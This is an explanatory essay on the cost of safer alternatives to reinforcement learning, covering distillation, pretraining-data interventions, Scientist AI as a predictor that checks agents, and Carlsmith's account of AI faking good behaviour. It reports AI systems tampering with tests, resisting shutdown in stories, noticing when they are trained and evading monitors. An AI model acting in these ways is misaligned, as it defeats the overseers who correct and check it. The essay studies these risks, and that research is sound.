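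Recent work sometimes omits the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective explicitly keeps the policy close to human behaviour.

### Copying a stronger model

All these methods gain safety by staying close to what people do, so they share human limits to some degree. Copies can be cheaper and more numerous than people, and a quantiliser can match people on their best days. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to allow "decently superhuman" performance, but not the best that RL could reach.

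Developers can raise the limit by distilling a stronger model instead of copying a person. In the simplest form, the student model learns from answers that the teacher model has written. It then has the same problem as the party planner that booked two bands, since it never learns what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't make. On-policy distillation avoids this. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for every next token along the way. Training then minimises

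KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher)

at each token, as *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. RL usually gives one score for a whole party plan, whereas a teacher gives feedback on each of its several hundred tokens.

Distillation takes much less computing time than RL. Alibaba's Qwen team used it for the smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the students learned first from the teachers' answers and then from the teachers' feedback on the students' own answers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that this took about a tenth of the computing time of RL and gave better results. The AI company Thinking Machines replicated the finding in *On-Policy Distillation*, matching RL on reasoning tests. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that this took 1,800 hours of processor time, compared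 with 17,920 for RL.

More recent experiments had similar results. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A variant of distillation raised the model's score from 10 to above 41 within 150 updates. RL had raised it to only about 25 by then, and to 35 after 240 updates.

These savings don't account for training the teacher, which in that experiment was a larger model that had already been through RL on the same task. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for repeating RL on every small model, but it can't replace the RL that made the teacher good. A developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger teacher to copy.

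Researchers are trying to get around this. NVIDIA trained its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after RL, and transfers what it learned to a larger model. That would make RL cheaper, but what the larger model learns would still come from RL.

A stronger teacher isn't always better either. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained copies of one student with different teachers and tested them on 172 programming problems. The best teacher was a copy of the student that had already improved through RL. It raised the student's score from 7.1 to 13.6 out of 100, while two stronger models brought it below 4. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the most capable teacher it tested was the least effective.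 *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that a teacher may penalise a student's correct solution because the teacher would have solved the problem differently.

### Do students inherit their teachers' faults?

If RL has taught the teacher to tamper with tests, a student that learns to match it will probably tamper too. The cost comparisons use scores in mathematics and programming, and a student that tampers could do well on those. Filtering the teacher's answers may not be enough to keep the student from learning to tamper, given the results on subliminal learning.

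On-policy distillation might pass on fewer faults than plain copying. The teacher scores only text that the student generates, and often only the few next tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Training therefore reinforces a trick little or not at all if the student would never begin it. But the Qwen3 recipe starts with plain copying, which can teach the student how to begin such a trick.

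Ma's best teacher shared a starting model with its student, and subliminal learning mostly occurs between models that share one. Developers who choose a teacher from a different family to avoid hidden traits may therefore get a less capable student. This is a guess, because the subliminal learning experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and on-policy distillation may behave differently.

Distillation is most useful to Christiano's agenda when developers have good reason to trust the teacher. The teacher could be an overseer with AI assistants, as in his scheme, or a model trained with a method such as MONA or GRAFT. Developers would then do most of the work of the safer method once, for the teacher, and could train many students from it with little further work.

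## Can pretraining be made safer without losing ability?

A distilled student copies a teacher that developers chose. In pretraining, a model copies everyone who wrote the text, and there is far too much of it for anyone to choose the writers with care. For a document x made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, training raises

log π(x) = log π(x₁) + log π(x₂ | x₁) + log π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

whether or not the document is true. As Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out, internet text includes falsehoods, insults, private details and buggy code, and a model learns to reproduce all of them.

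Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation rests on how rarely people do catastrophic things. But developers ask the finished model to play an AI assistant, and much of the writing about AI is alarming. Suppose a story begins, "The AI that was planning the party found out that the host meant to switch it off." A model that predicts text well will continue the story with the AI resisting, because such stories tend to go that way. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI, it may use the same stories to predict its own actions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment and ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

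### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of longer and better text, a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline read the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a list of terms such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI" picked out about 9% of the web text and 8% of the midtraining text. The researchers replaced these documents with repeats of others.
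- Two more models read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. One model read documents where the AI behaves badly, and the other read documents where it behaves well and the text explains why.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no documents.

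| Text about AI | Misaligned answers, covered questions | Misaligned answers, other questions | Covered questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on the good documents clearly reduced misalignment, even on questions the documents did not cover. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model guessing between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the baseline's 45% may partly reflect guessing about what an AI would do. But filtering lowered the rate, which guessing alone would not explain.

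The last column shows the rate after fine-tuning on about two million conversations and further training on pairs of better and worse responses, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The benefit of the good documents survived this training and another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can target bad behaviour more easily in a model that has already learned to represent it.

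The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

The kind of document also mattered. Fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less. This may be because most of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because the successful documents closely resembled the test.

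On seven tests of general ability, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the training data included synthetic text about well-behaved AI. Most of the loss came from easy science questions (85% to 74%) and physical common sense (66% to 55%). A model trained on synthetic text about badly behaved AI scored 46%, so the loss probably has more to do with adding synthetic text than with the good behaviour in it. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but it might matter to a company that competes on such scores.

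A model can also do well on the test without these documents. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size with much better general scores (64%), was trained without them and gave misaligned answers to 8% of the covered questions under the same instruction.

### Labelling the bad text

Korbak and colleagues had tried a different approach in 2023, which keeps the bad text but tells the model that it is bad. An automatic scorer rates every sentence, or every line of code, and the developers put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns to predict the markers along with the text:

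log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …)

where s₁, s₂, … are the sentences and c₁, c₂, … their markers. When people use the model, developers start its output with the "good" marker. The model has then learned from all the text but imitates only the better part.

The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, very small even at the time, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the experiments on reducing offensive text, the average probability of toxicity, as judged by a classifier, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. The same classifier had supplied the markers, so part of the gain may reflect its quirks. Hostile prompts could still bring out offensive text, and ten rounds of searching for worse prompts did not find them all.

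The markers had little effect on language ability, and the marked models roughly matched ordinary ones on a reading test and a set of language-understanding tasks. Discarding the worst documents also reduced bad output, but in two of the three experiments it moved the model furthest from GPT-3. The researchers used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability. In the code experiment, however, where the aim was to follow a style guide, the marked model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one. On the measure that allowed 100 attempts, only discarding bad files closed the gap.

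### Rewriting the bad text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. They first scored web text from 0 to 5 for harm. An AI then rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The AI turned the worst documents, scoring 4 or 5, into conversations where an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into short moral lessons.

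All the models refused nearly every harmful request after ordinary safety training. The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety but tends to wear refusals away. This table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after that step, and the average score on nine tests of general ability:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeed | General ability |
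|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Maini and colleagues found that filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data made the model less safe when used alone. They think that a model that has never seen such material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues found that filtering helped, but they removed text about AI and measured the model's predictions of what an AI would do, so both results can be right.

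The last component brought the rate down to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, an algorithm called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely each is to produce the marker next, and drops the riskiest half. Every response therefore takes more computation, and the table of general ability does not cover SafeBeam. The researchers also contradict themselves about harmless requests, reporting a modest rise in refusals in one place and no ill effect in another.

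Scoring the text looks expensive at this scale. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read a token and about 6 to train on it. If a scorer with M parameters reads everything that a model with N parameters trains on, it adds

2M / 6N = M / 3N

to the cost of training. Maini and colleagues used a scorer with 7 billion parameters for a model with 1.7 billion, which comes to about 137%. For a model with 700 billion parameters, the same scorer would add only 0.3%. The overhead shrinks as models grow, which is what Christiano hoped for in a safer counterpart. It only stays that small if a small scorer is good enough, and subtler problems than insults and bomb recipes may need a larger one.

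### The same idea in reinforcement learning

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that rewarded good behaviour near the end of training instead of describing it near the beginning. The experiment tested whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to another, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

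They had a language model write realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, in subjects from health to engineering. In one, a user wants to push new firmware to 620 warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a VIP visit. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the reward was based on these criteria. The conversations replaced 5% of the usual RL data, and the comparison model trained for as long on the usual data alone.

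The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training on the same conversations with an ordinary reward for helpfulness brought no significant improvement, so the gains came from the criteria.

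The model showed no sign of lost ability. Its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering test. It refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. On the 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

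The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. This looks like the protection that Tice and colleagues failed to get from documents. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. The evidence on hostile prompts is better because both models in that test had received the same amount of RL. A prompt asking for bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and the new model's by 0.12.

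### When should developers add such data?

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents later. They trained one model on them only in midtraining, and another in a short extra stage afterwards, mixing the documents half and half with text the model had already seen.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Misaligned answers before later training | After later training | General ability |
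|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% | 45% |
| In midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% | 47% |
| In a short stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The short stage did about as well as training on the documents throughout, with a tenth of the documents, half the loss of ability and only about 0.2% more pretraining. Developers can also add this stage to an existing base model. When the model wasn't instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, training on the documents throughout did slightly better, at 13% compared with 15%.

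Other results favour starting early. Korbak and colleagues found that markers used from the beginning reduced leaks of private details more than markers introduced halfway through. When Maini and colleagues introduced their warning marker only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when the marker was used from pretraining onwards. A plausible reason the best timing differs is that a label has to be present while the model learns the harmful text, whereas a document about how AI behaves can be added later, when the model is about to take on that role.

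The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining can depend on how the model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave models only harmless text at first and added the rewritten text and refusals later. With ordinary text generation, models were usually safest straight after pretraining if these were added 20% or 60% of the way through. With SafeBeam, adding them from the start was best. Starting early did not reduce general ability, which averaged 37.2% with the earliest start and 35.6% to 36.7% with the others.

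None of these studies compared documents in pretraining with rewards in RL on the same model. For a developer who already has a base model, the short stage of training on documents and the 5% of RL data both seem to require few resources, and the developer could use both.

### What small models cannot show

Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak for serious work as agents, so Tice and colleagues could test only which of two written options a model picks. After RLHF, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model misbehaved only in agent tasks, and a multiple-choice test could easily miss misbehaviour of that kind.

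The later training in this experiment also left out RL on reasoning and agent tasks, which leading developers use heavily. Nobody knows how much of the documents' effect would remain if that RL rewarded cheating. Jose and Stastny gave a much larger model synthetic documents that made it more misaligned after RL, but those documents defended cheating instead of showing good behaviour.

The documents describe the dilemmas that safety researchers put in their tests and state which choice is right. A small model trained on them probably just becomes more likely to make that choice, but a stronger model that can recognise a test could also learn which answer the testers want. Its score would improve in the same way.

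Using a larger model could also help. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models return more strongly to what they learned in pretraining, which would make the effects of both good and bad documents last longer. It is unclear whether a larger model would need the same number of good documents or the same share of its training data. If it needed the same share, say one percent, developers would have to generate and check 200 billion tokens for a 20-trillion-token dataset, compared with 5 billion for a 500-billion-token one.

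Larger experiments could answer some of these questions, but each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $35,000 to train, which is why there was only one of each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A developer can repeat a week of fine-tuning that goes wrong, but few could afford to pretrain a frontier model again to test whether replacing 1% of the text would make it safer.

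## Could a system that only predicts replace one trained to act?

Better pretraining text can change what kind of agent developers get, but the result is still an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. For example, a party host could ask how likely it is that forty guests will fit in the garden, and the system would answer with a probability. It would not be rewarded based on how the party went.

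Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call a system that only predicts Scientist AI. They think people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could affect the world only through its answers. By their definition, a system has goals if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a model trained only to give accurate probabilities of rain has no preference about the weather.

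Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. In *Introducing LawZero*, he questions whether it is still wise to model AI on humans, who have biases and can deceive, as AI approaches human ability.

### How Scientist AI would work

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations of the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. A theory T gets more weight if it fits the data D well and is short:

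P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits)

Each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the weighted average of what the theories predict:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(y | x, T)

Suppose a host wants to hire a new kind of foam machine, and two theories explain all the past reports about it equally well. According to one, the foam is harmless and the chance of injury is 0.1%. According to the other, the foam reacts with a common floor cleaner and the chance is 40%. The host rejects any risk above 1%.

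| Extra length of the alarming theory | Its weight | Average chance of injury | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | Reject |
| 3 bits | 11% | 4.5% | Reject |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.14% | Accept |

An ordinary network might settle on the harmless theory and report 0.1%, because its training doesn't require it to keep both. Averaging makes the system cautious as long as the alarming theory is reasonably simple. But a theory's length depends on the language used to write it, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open. Averaging also misses any danger that none of the theories include. If the foam is harmless, the host gives it up unnecessarily.

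*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which a Predictor gives the probabilities and an Explainer suggests statements that might help explain the data.

Developers would first rewrite the training text to separate facts from claims, entering only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. Suppose a caterer writes on its website that its kitchen is nut-free. A language model learns to produce sentences like that one. The Predictor would instead learn from a record that this claim appeared on the website on a certain date. The Explainer must include "the kitchen is nut-free" among its possible explanations for the claim, perhaps alongside the caterer's wish to attract customers. When a host asks about nuts, the Predictor should then estimate whether the claim is true rather than repeat what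 caterers usually write. Similarly, a story about an AI resisting shutdown would become a record that somebody wrote such a story, which should give the Predictor less reason to imitate the AI in it.

Training would also ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer asked to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The player could predict a defeat and then make it happen by playing badly. A predictor could learn a similar trick if developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after people had seen them. LawZero would therefore train on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. Companies would find the rule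 hard to follow, because they could not choose the version their customers liked best.

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the program withholds it. More exactly, the program withholds an answer if

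log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α

where p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer, p₀ is the probability without it, and α is a limit that the designers choose. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%.

### What LawZero has proved and tested

LawZero's main result is a theorem about the worry that a predictor might contain an agent with its own aims. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose released answers raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective, and show that

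P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that a suitable C exists. The result depends on C and R being small, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

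Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small by imagining that the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

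But errors in neural networks are often correlated. A Predictor that wrongly treats emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had this flaw, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their estimate of R can fail if harmful errors follow directions in which a network can change a lot without much change in its training score.

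They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so any increase would be accidental. This is plausible, and they suggest a way to test it together with R. Researchers would train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. This test could refute the claim if it turned up many, but it could not prove it.

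The theorem also measures danger using an ideal Predictor's predictions from the same data, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

The announcement of the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument is that the training objective rewards accuracy and penalises the errors that deception would require. That may be true within this design, but the alignment tax remains unknown because LawZero has not compared a Predictor with an agent trained by RL on the same budget.

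Very little experimental evidence exists so far. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment, which tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique used in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained.

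The rest is still planned. Bengio and colleagues list what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. It aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*.

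### Predicting useful human work

Developers already have predictors of a sort, because a base model predicts text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) studies how to get useful work from such a model by choosing what it predicts. For example, a developer could give it the title and opening of a paper by an excellent alignment researcher and let it predict the rest. This needs no RL or new kind of training, so it takes far fewer resources to try than Scientist AI. However, the model predicts what somebody would write, and that text may be false.

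It may also predict the wrong author. Suppose the model thinks there is a 1% chance that a malicious AI wrote the paper. If the opening could equally well have come from a human or the AI, the chance stays at 1%. But suppose the developer asks for a breakthrough that a human would achieve in one paper out of 10,000 and the AI in one out of 10. The chance that the model is now predicting the AI's work is

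(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

*Conditioning Predictive Models* states the general problem that asking a model for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Quantilisers have a similar weakness. A carefully written opening can make a human author more likely, but Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers will eventually have to accept more of one risk to reduce another. The model may also be a deceptive agent that only appears to predict.

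They still think the method is useful for planning how to reduce AI risks. If the model assigns a quite low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing, asking it to predict a world where things went well can work much better than hoping for one.

### Can a predictor compete with an agent?

A host may want a system that books the hall and orders the food, not one that only gives probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can be part of such a system if the acting is left to people or to a program they can read and audit. The program might list possible actions, use the Predictor to forecast the consequences of each, and choose one.

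That system is an agent, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that users could create one, even by accident, by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. People can at least inspect a goal written into a program, but it can be as flawed as any reward. A program that chooses plans by the guests' predicted ratings may well choose the feedback form that asks only about the cake. An honest Predictor would help here, but only if the host thinks to ask whether the ratings would reflect the guests' opinion of the party.

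An agent of this kind may also be slow. If a task has 50 steps, with 20 options at each step and two queries about each option, the program makes 2,000 queries. An agent trained with RL chooses only 50 actions, because it did its searching during training. Developers could speed up the Predictor by training it on the results of its actions, but Bengio and colleagues rule this out because it would bring back the pressure to steer the world. They would let a trained component choose searches and other tools, as long as it is rewarded for better predictions. They leave the design of a full agent to later work.

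Exact averaging is impossible for most questions. If a question leaves 100 relevant yes-or-no facts unstated, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations. The proponents suggest training a neural network to approximate the average, so that most of the computation happens once, in training. For harder questions, the Explainer can suggest a few explanations to average over. The proponents expect answers to become more accurate with more computation, and would have the system withhold an answer when it is too uncertain.

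But averaging over only a few explanations makes the system less cautious. In the second row of the foam example, the alarming theory has a weight of 11%. If the system picked 20 theories at random, with probability equal to their weights, it would miss the alarming one about 9% of the time. It would miss a theory with a weight of 1% about 82% of the time.

The system could instead search for the most alarming theory that is still plausible. Bengio and others published a limit on harm based on this idea in 2025. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft forum post, points out that the proof assumes the true theory is among those being considered.

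Scientist AI could be cheaper than expected if the world resembles Go, whose rules fit on about a page even though playing well takes a large network. A system could then learn fairly short theories from limited data and use them to generate as many practice questions as it needs. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the theories itself. Researchers have tried the proposed averaging methods only on short theories in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than those of leading models.

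### Checking agents and helping researchers

A developer could also keep an ordinary agent and use the predictor to check its actions. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the chance is too high. According to Be Giant, this will be Scientist AI's first use.

Using a predictor to check an agent avoids having to replace the agent, but developers still need a competitive predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. If each check takes two questions, and each question costs as much as one of the agent's actions, checking every action triples the running cost. Developers could save money by checking only the riskier actions. An agent that keeps proposing new actions until one is approved may also find harmful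 actions that the predictor misses.

The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate risks. This is much cheaper than training Scientist AI from scratch, but the model would already have learned from imitation and perhaps RL, so most of the safety argument would not apply. The 2025 paper proposes this version despite its weaker assurances because dangerous agents might arrive before the full system is ready.

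A predictor may be better suited to research than to commercial work. Scientists often want to know which explanation is most likely and which experiment would settle the question, and they can run the experiment themselves. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to study how to build more capable AI safely. If Leike is right that alignment research can tolerate a high alignment tax, a slow and expensive predictor might still be worth using there.

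## Why is it hard to get safety and capability together?

Most of the proposed alternatives face the same few obstacles. These come from the limits of what people can judge or test, the way developers build AI systems, and how little anyone knows about what training selects.

### Strategies that nobody would approve

In most safe alternatives, a person, perhaps helped by AI assistants, decides what training reinforces. This seems to exclude strategies that nobody would have approved in advance, and those may be the most valuable. MONA, quantilisers and plain copying all lose most of them. Safety and capability conflict almost by definition if superhuman ability consists largely of such strategies.

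Safety and capability can conflict in Go because the reward is exact. A program can play millions of games against itself and count the points, so an overseer who vetoed strange moves would only make it play worse. Formal mathematics is similar, because a program can check every step of a proof.

Most tasks have no such exact reward. The guests' ratings of a party leave out the neighbours, some effects appear months later, and the agent can't hold a million parties to find out what works. Suppose a plan scores highly but nobody understands it. If it is brilliant, the host gains G, and if it only exploits a flaw in the score, the host loses L. The host should accept it only if the probability that it is brilliant is above

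L / (L + G)

A plan that would either save $1,000 or lose $10,000 needs about a 91% chance of success to break even on average. Refusing such plans is therefore often sensible outside games like Go. But a rival who takes the gamble will come out ahead whenever it succeeds, and Christiano wanted to remove this kind of pressure.

The size of the loss depends on how many good strategies people would fail to recognise. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained with RL for reasoning learned to match problems to strategies already in the pretraining data. Choosing between these strategies sometimes mattered more than improving them. If that is typical, an overseer could recognise much of what makes RL effective. But those results come from a single experimental setup, and longer training may rely more on strategies that people have never written down.

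### Good behaviour that nobody can test

Suppose an AI agent has behaved well in every test, and someone now wants to give it access to a bank account. Developers can test it with a fake account, but they would have to risk real money to find out what it would do with a real account it could empty unnoticed. For a much more capable system, the equivalent might be a chance to take over the developer's computers, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

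Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives. In his terms, an input is dangerous if it gives the AI a genuine chance to go rogue successfully, and safe if it doesn't. He divides the work into four steps:

1. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and can judge accurately whether it does.
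2. They make sure that it isn't faking, which would mean behaving well on safe inputs in order to mislead them about dangerous ones.
3. They study how its behaviour carries over from one situation to another, until they have good reason to believe that it will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will meet.
4. They give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth step may be fairly straightforward and the other three very hard. Five problems make those three harder. Developers may misjudge the AI's behaviour, or recognise good behaviour but fail to produce it. They may lack data on the situations that matter. The AI may work against their tests, and developers can't see clearly how it thinks.

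Amplification and debate mainly help with the first step. MONA and GRAFT change what an agent learns from situations that developers can already observe. All four methods still depend on the third step if the agent is to have real power.

Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations, even if the AI isn't faking anything. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated world learned to visit spheres in the correct order alongside an expert partner that did the same. Researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner even as the agent lost reward. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always produced the intended behaviour.

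Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in such failures. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out most, drive how agents generalise. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch a red key might then fetch red things or keys, depending on whether the colour or the shape stands out more. Carlsmith's third step needs findings of this kind, but a rule about salient features is far from enough to support a confident prediction about a bank account.

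Carlsmith still sees reasons for hope. If developers can rule out faking, the AI isn't trying to hide how its behaviour will change, and developers can study similar changes where nothing is at stake. He thinks experiments on behaviour could be very powerful, especially if AI systems do much of the work. Developers could also use tools that make an AI's thinking more transparent. But he accepts that the known approaches to preventing faking could easily fail, and he doubts that his four steps deserve to be called a plan.

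Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that an AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, which is a weaker requirement than the worst-case argument Christiano asked for. Carlsmith concedes that if an AI has some long-term goal and its other motives rule out one strategy, it might still find the nearest strategy they allow. For instance, an agent that refuses to steal from the host might talk the host into a generous gift.

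Until someone can take the third step with confidence, the cautious choice is to keep agents away from dangerous inputs. This also carries an alignment tax, because an agent without access to money can't book a hall.

### Planning and other gaps in coverage

Christiano's scheme for RL applies only to parts of a system that learn end to end, where training shapes the whole path from situation to action. He therefore named RL that plans extensively using a learned model of the world as a likely obstacle. A party planner of this kind would imagine many possible parties, predict how each would go, score the predictions, and carry out the highest-scoring plan.

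An overseer's judgements can train the part that does the scoring. But the search takes place later, when the agent is in use, and it picks whatever scores highest, including plans that score highly by mistake. Say that 1 in 10,000 possible plans is a disaster that the scorer mistakes for the best party ever. A planner that examines n plans at random will come across at least one of these with probability

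1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a planner's score is wrong for one plan in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the chance that a search includes at least one wrongly scored plan is about 1% for 100 plans and more than 99.99% for 100,000. More search usually makes a planner more capable, but it also makes it more likely to encounter these errors, and no overseer gets a chance to correct the score along the way. The planner's model of the world can also be wrong, or represent the world in a way that people can't follow. A safer counterpart to planning needs a trustworthy model, a trustworthy score and a search that doesn't select for faults in either.

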